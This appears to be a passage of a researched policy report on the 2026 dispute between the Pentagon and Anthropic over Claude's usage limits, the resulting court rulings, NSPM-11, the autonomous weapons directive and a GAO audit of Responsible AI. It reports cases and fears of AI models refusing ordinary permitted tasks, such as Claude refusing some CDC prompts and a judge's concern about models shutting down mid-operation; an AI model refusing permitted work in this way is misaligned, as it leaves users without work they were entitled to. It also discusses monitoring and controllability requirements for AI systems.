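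In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how those limits worked, drawing on mostly undisputed facts. Anthropic restricts its commercial model, Claude, by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and having customers agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

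The Pentagon had raised no security objection to these terms, and while they were in place it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that offers commercial models to Pentagon staff. During those talks, officials told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

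Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from December 2025 to March 2026. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December explains much of the officials' anger. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. The two accounts are compatible, because a company may see offering exceptions on request as flexible even if a commander who needs one during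 an operation has to wait for its answer.

In February Michael told investors that he still wanted all four companies, but that "we have to be able to use any model for all lawful use cases". He said that the Pentagon's safeguards must override a supplier's, and that it would be "extremely dangerous" if an AI agent stopped working in use because of its maker's built-in safeguards.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would treat the company as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential.

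Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

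The formal designation followed on 3 March. Congress created the power to make such designations in 2010 to protect military systems from adversaries who might sabotage or subvert them. Michael justified the decision in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He added that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, he told Amodei in an email about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

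### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In March Lin temporarily blocked the government's ban on Claude. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work but could keep serving other agencies, and contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

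Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August, and Anthropic won almost every claim. By then the government had dropped most of Michael's argument. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust a company so critical of it. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper hearing beforehand. She also held that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

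The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim that it was retaliatory. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

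Lin had unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. This answers Michael's fear of sabotage, but only part of Katsas's concern, because a model may refuse a task without anyone interfering. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But the two bans were contract terms, and deleting them would not by itself have made Claude less likely to refuse. The risk Katsas described therefore gives little support to the demand that Anthropic delete them.

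On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. In late November 2026, one designation had been struck down, but the other was still in force, which was enough to keep Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts.

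### What the other companies accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on classified networks. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use". The Washington Examiner reported that Michael told CNBC the Pentagon had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

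The public knows little about what limits, if any, these agreements contain. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reported that one company, which it did not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so he was not a neutral judge, and the records do not show whether he was right. By September the government had released one contract covering OpenAI's work on classified networks, but no equivalent contracts for Google, xAI or Anthropic.

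*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the phrase came from a Pentagon draft, and that it had rejected the wording and the final agreement left it out. The Pentagon also denied having agreed to it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. An "any lawful use" clause cannot make a model refuse less, because it changes what the customer may request and has no effect on how the model responds.

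### Who should set the limits

The officials mainly argue that the elected president and Congress have the authority to make law and command the armed forces, which unelected company executives lack. Hegseth put this crudely in April, when he told senators that an unnamed man, clearly Amodei, was "an ideological lunatic who shouldn't have sole decision-making over what we do". Michael argues more practically that the Pentagon has its own safeguards and that commanders cannot plan around different restrictions from each supplier.

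Officials also said that Anthropic's limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. This argument is weaker because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite it, as the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered in June 2026. Hegseth told the same senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was "not making lethal decisions". If so, Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have restricted anything the Pentagon was doing at the time, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to change that practice later.

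Critics doubt that the Pentagon's own safeguards are strong enough on their own. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues that the Pentagon has sharply cut its central work on weapons testing and civilian harm, and that secrecy often prevents Congress and the public from checking whether it follows the laws of war. It also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data about companies' proprietary systems to monitor them, a problem DIU had in 2022.

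In his best reply, Amodei wrote to Michael that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. Under the Pentagon's own "reliable" principle, officials should want to know when a supplier thinks its product is unfit for a task. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where better technology or test results could change whether a model is fit. It works less well for surveillance, because Amodei also objected to what the law allows, and officials have a stronger claim that this decision belongs to Congress.

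Lauren Kahn, who once worked at the Pentagon and is now an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the May agreements "a really good thing" and "long overdue". She was welcoming access to the models, not punishment of a company that sets limits. Groups of former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the dispute over its punishment. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the panel's decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

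The officials' argument about their authority justifies refusing Anthropic's terms and buying from another company, which the Pentagon had done by May, but it does not show that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. The government's own conduct makes that harder to believe. In April, senior White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws, and according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

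### Michael's demand for safeguards

On 4 June 2026 Michael said that AI companies "have a responsibility" to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Michael was worried about what he called "cyber weapons", and that Mythos was an example.

This is consistent with his position on usage policies if he believes companies should restrain everyone except the Pentagon. A military user is subject to law, orders and Pentagon policy, while a hacker with Mythos has no chain of command. A supplier can apply this distinction by selling a separate government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

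Michael's two positions on companies' judgment are harder to reconcile. In February he rejected Anthropic's judgment that Claude was not ready for one military use, but in June he expected companies to recognise when their models were too dangerous for some uses and to act on it. He could reply that the Pentagon tests models itself before deploying them, and Lin's account of the approval process supports this. But that reply depends on thorough testing, and Hegseth had listed testing in his memo among the things that slow the Pentagon down.

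## Rewriting the rules and checking compliance, June to December 2026

On 5 June 2026, a day after Michael told AI companies to take more care with dangerous models, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It adopted much of the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute as policy, extended that policy to the intelligence agencies, and gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

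### What NSPM-11 requires

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for leaving the government dependent on single vendors. He ordered national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay", but required that the AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies test it. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which is close to the Pentagon's "governable" principle. Robustness means performing well even outside the conditions a system was built for, and the Pentagon had removed that word from the Defense Innovation Board's draft in 2020. The memorandum does not name the ethical principles. It has no equivalent of the "traceable" principle, and the only bias it prohibits is ideological.

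Agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on, or make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company can fail this test just by having the ability to do these things, even if it never threatens to. Anthropic seems to pass for models the Pentagon already has, since Judge Lin had unrebutted evidence that it cannot alter them or switch them off. It is less clear whether models that refuse some requests would pass, because the company trained them and an official could argue that the refusals are a way to prevent use.

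The approval requirement could help the people who enforce the Pentagon's own rules. In 2022 DIU found that most suppliers were slow or reluctant to share how they updated their models. A drone maker whose contract followed the memorandum would have to report a material change to its targeting software before releasing it, and testers could hold the release until they had checked the change. How much this helps would depend on what officials count as "material", which the memorandum does not define, and on whether the Pentagon has enough testers.

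Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations that concern civil liberties, not the use of force. They may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. The surveillance ban does not address Amodei's objection that the law itself allowed too much surveillance.

Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. A single refusal in a negotiation would not obviously amount to a pattern. Agency heads can terminate for default, when a company has failed to perform, or for the government's convenience, which requires no fault. They may grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each one to the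 White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's lawyers told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) to expect the memorandum's policies to appear as contract requirements.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum as part of a more cautious turn by the administration, citing its testing requirements and ban on unlawful surveillance. He also reads it as a response to the Anthropic dispute, meant to prevent further "corporate overreach". The second reading fits the text better, because Trump's new penalties apply to companies, while he told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

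Trump's memorandum contains little about agreeing on rules with other countries. It does not mention the Political Declaration, so it neither withdraws nor renews American support. The intelligence agencies must study foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness, and the State Department must plan with allies how to address the threats they find. The memorandum thus treats some foreign rules as a danger, whereas in 2023 the United States was asking other governments to adopt rules like its own.

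### The overdue weapons directive

Hegseth's deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 was 3 September 2026, but there was no public sign of an update by early December, so the 2023 version still seems to apply. Trump had given few instructions about the update's content. It must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the rest of NSPM-11. The order does not mention human judgment or senior review, which leaves Hegseth free to keep, tighten or drop those requirements. After the update, the Pentagon must review the directive every year, whereas the first version stood for a decade. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought any policy on this technology might be out of date within six months, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

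A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military was "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that the directive maintained this. The 2023 directive does not require this, since it permits weapons that choose their own targets. If officials want a person in the loop for every strike, they will have to add that requirement to the new version.

The same official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This agrees with the "responsible" principle. It also helps to explain why officials have so little patience with limits that a supplier builds into its model, which look like interference if military personnel are the ones responsible for obeying the law.

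Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what was guiding the rewrite, and had not received a reply when NOTUS published its article. He feared that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, was less worried. He trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and thought the human role in using force was a good subject for legislation.

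Much of the argument outside the Pentagon is about definitions. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the software commanding many drones may soon choose the targets. They want the directive to cover "any agent" that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether in a munition or in command software.

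Suppose a unit launches twenty attack drones, each of which flies only to the target it receives. An official who examined the drones one at a time might class them as semi-autonomous. But if the command software picks the targets without an operator, the drones and the software together function as an autonomous weapon. Under the proposed definition, the software would clearly need senior review. Replicator's swarm software raised the same difficulty. The change would also bring more commercial products under the directive, because companies such as Anduril and AeroVironment sell command software for their own drones.

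In one passage, Bondar and Mande place any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill" within the directive's scope. That could include programs that only suggest targets to a person, which their own definition would exclude. Still, they want the military to start experimenting with autonomy now, and to own its command software so that a company's chief executive has no say over it.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Tan (2026) also favours updating the definitions over replacing them. Tan complains that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

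### Bills to put the directive into law

Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence authorisation bill that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, as Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spells out what it requires. Systems would have to:

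- allow operators to supervise them, and to intervene or stop them;
- include fail-safes that permit manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The record-keeping rule would make it harder for suppliers to keep their algorithms secret, because their weapons would have to log the reasons for choosing each target.

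The draft would also write the senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and create a register of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that the draft would also bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, and require the Pentagon to share details of its safety testing with Congress.

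A statute would bind officials more tightly than the directive does, because Hegseth could not rewrite it and his Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Other Democrats wanted stricter rules. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have banned AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch decisions, and several proposals gave more specific protection against domestic surveillance. The draft assigns the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

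The House version tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves it more discretion. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's draft, so the draft's stricter rules had not passed either chamber.

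The official who gave NOTUS a statement took no position on the bill and said that the military complies with all laws and established policies. Officials had given Anthropic much the same answer when the company asked for limits in its contract.

### The audit of October 2026

On 14 October GAO, Congress's audit office, published its review of how the Pentagon carries out Responsible AI. It had surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, asking each about one AI project. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the project descriptions were current to March 2026. GAO compared the projects, which included automatic target recognition and AI agents, with the six tenets in Hicks's 2021 memorandum.

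| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | Four officials said none were |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven officials expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies in the component's guidance | Nine components had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in the component's guidance | Seven components had taken steps |

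Six offices had identified risks, which is not a bad sign, since a team has to find a risk before it can reduce it. The four that had found none may deserve a closer look, although some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The answers about requirements are more troubling, because four projects had apparently gone ahead without Responsible AI in their specifications. The doubts about monitoring recall the weakness DIU found in 2022.

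NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, on one reason for the uneven results. She said the tenets are in a memo, which is "not a department instruction". The tenets were not rules, though officials understood that they mattered.

GAO also found that the working council Hicks had put in charge of coordination did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from other components' practices while it built its own oversight system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit. The council has resumed meeting but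 still has no charter, and GAO warned that it might lapse again.

In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts, including an AI ethicist, for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include assessing and testing AI. Only three of the posts were filled in February 2026. By then the Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher. In April, nearly four years after the Pentagon published its implementation plan, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

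GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on earlier recommendations about AI staff and collaboration. The Pentagon agreed by email to the two CDAO recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, and it did not answer when NPR asked for a date. CDAO officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised under Michael. Hegseth had complained in a speech at SpaceX in January about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", so he may not make expanding the division or the council's work a priority.

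The audit contains one piece of evidence that suppliers contribute to these gaps. The Air Force said in its response that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. DIU had the same problem in 2022, and it makes the "traceable" principle hard to meet. The other causes officials described were internal, such as the idle council, the empty posts and, for the Marine Corps, a lack of Responsible AI tools on classified systems.

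GAO warned that its results from ten projects do not generalise to the whole department, and the sample is too small to compare commercial systems with ones the Pentagon built. In the survey, officials described their own organisations' projects, and suppliers had no chance to reply. The officials answered months before Hegseth's January memo and almost a year before NSPM-11, so their answers cannot show whether either order made compliance better or worse.

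### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It would be the twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Hegseth wants it in place by 1 October 2027. The plan had grown since April, when he promised Congress only a "sub-unified command", which would sit below an existing combatant command. Planned funding had also grown. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator, began with $225 million in late 2025, and the fiscal 2027 budget request sought about $54 billion for it, according to CSIS.

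Hegseth chose DIU's director, Owen West, to lead the preparations, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). West, a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, took leave from DIU to become chief executive of Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to set up the command. His deputy is Max Strasiser, a senior chief in the Navy SEALs, and both report directly to Hegseth. West is responsible for "strategic risk, resources, and scale". He ran the Pentagon's commercial buying at DIU and now has a large part in designing the command that will use what DIU buys.

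Neither Hegseth's speech nor the project's later instructions, as Vincent describes them, addressed responsible use rules. Directive 3000.09 would cover the new command. But Hegseth wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units and let "warfighters and engineers and entrepreneurs" revise their systems quickly together, whereas senior review sends decisions up to a few top officials. When a unit and a supplier rewrite a drone's software in the field, someone nearby has to recognise that the change needs a new review, and Hegseth did not explain who would do that.

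In the same speech, he also announced a study of the future of warfare and the technology the military will need. Michael is commissioning it, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich are leading it. Musk's and Luckey's companies both sell to the Pentagon. Evidently officials still want industry's advice on which technologies to pursue, even though they reject its views on how the military may use them.

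Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo in which West and Strasiser set the next deadlines, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump a choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but they wrote that without it Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate committee's draft bill would both create a similar command and set rules on human judgment. If Hegseth relies on the powers he already has, the command could start work before Congress passes any of those rules.
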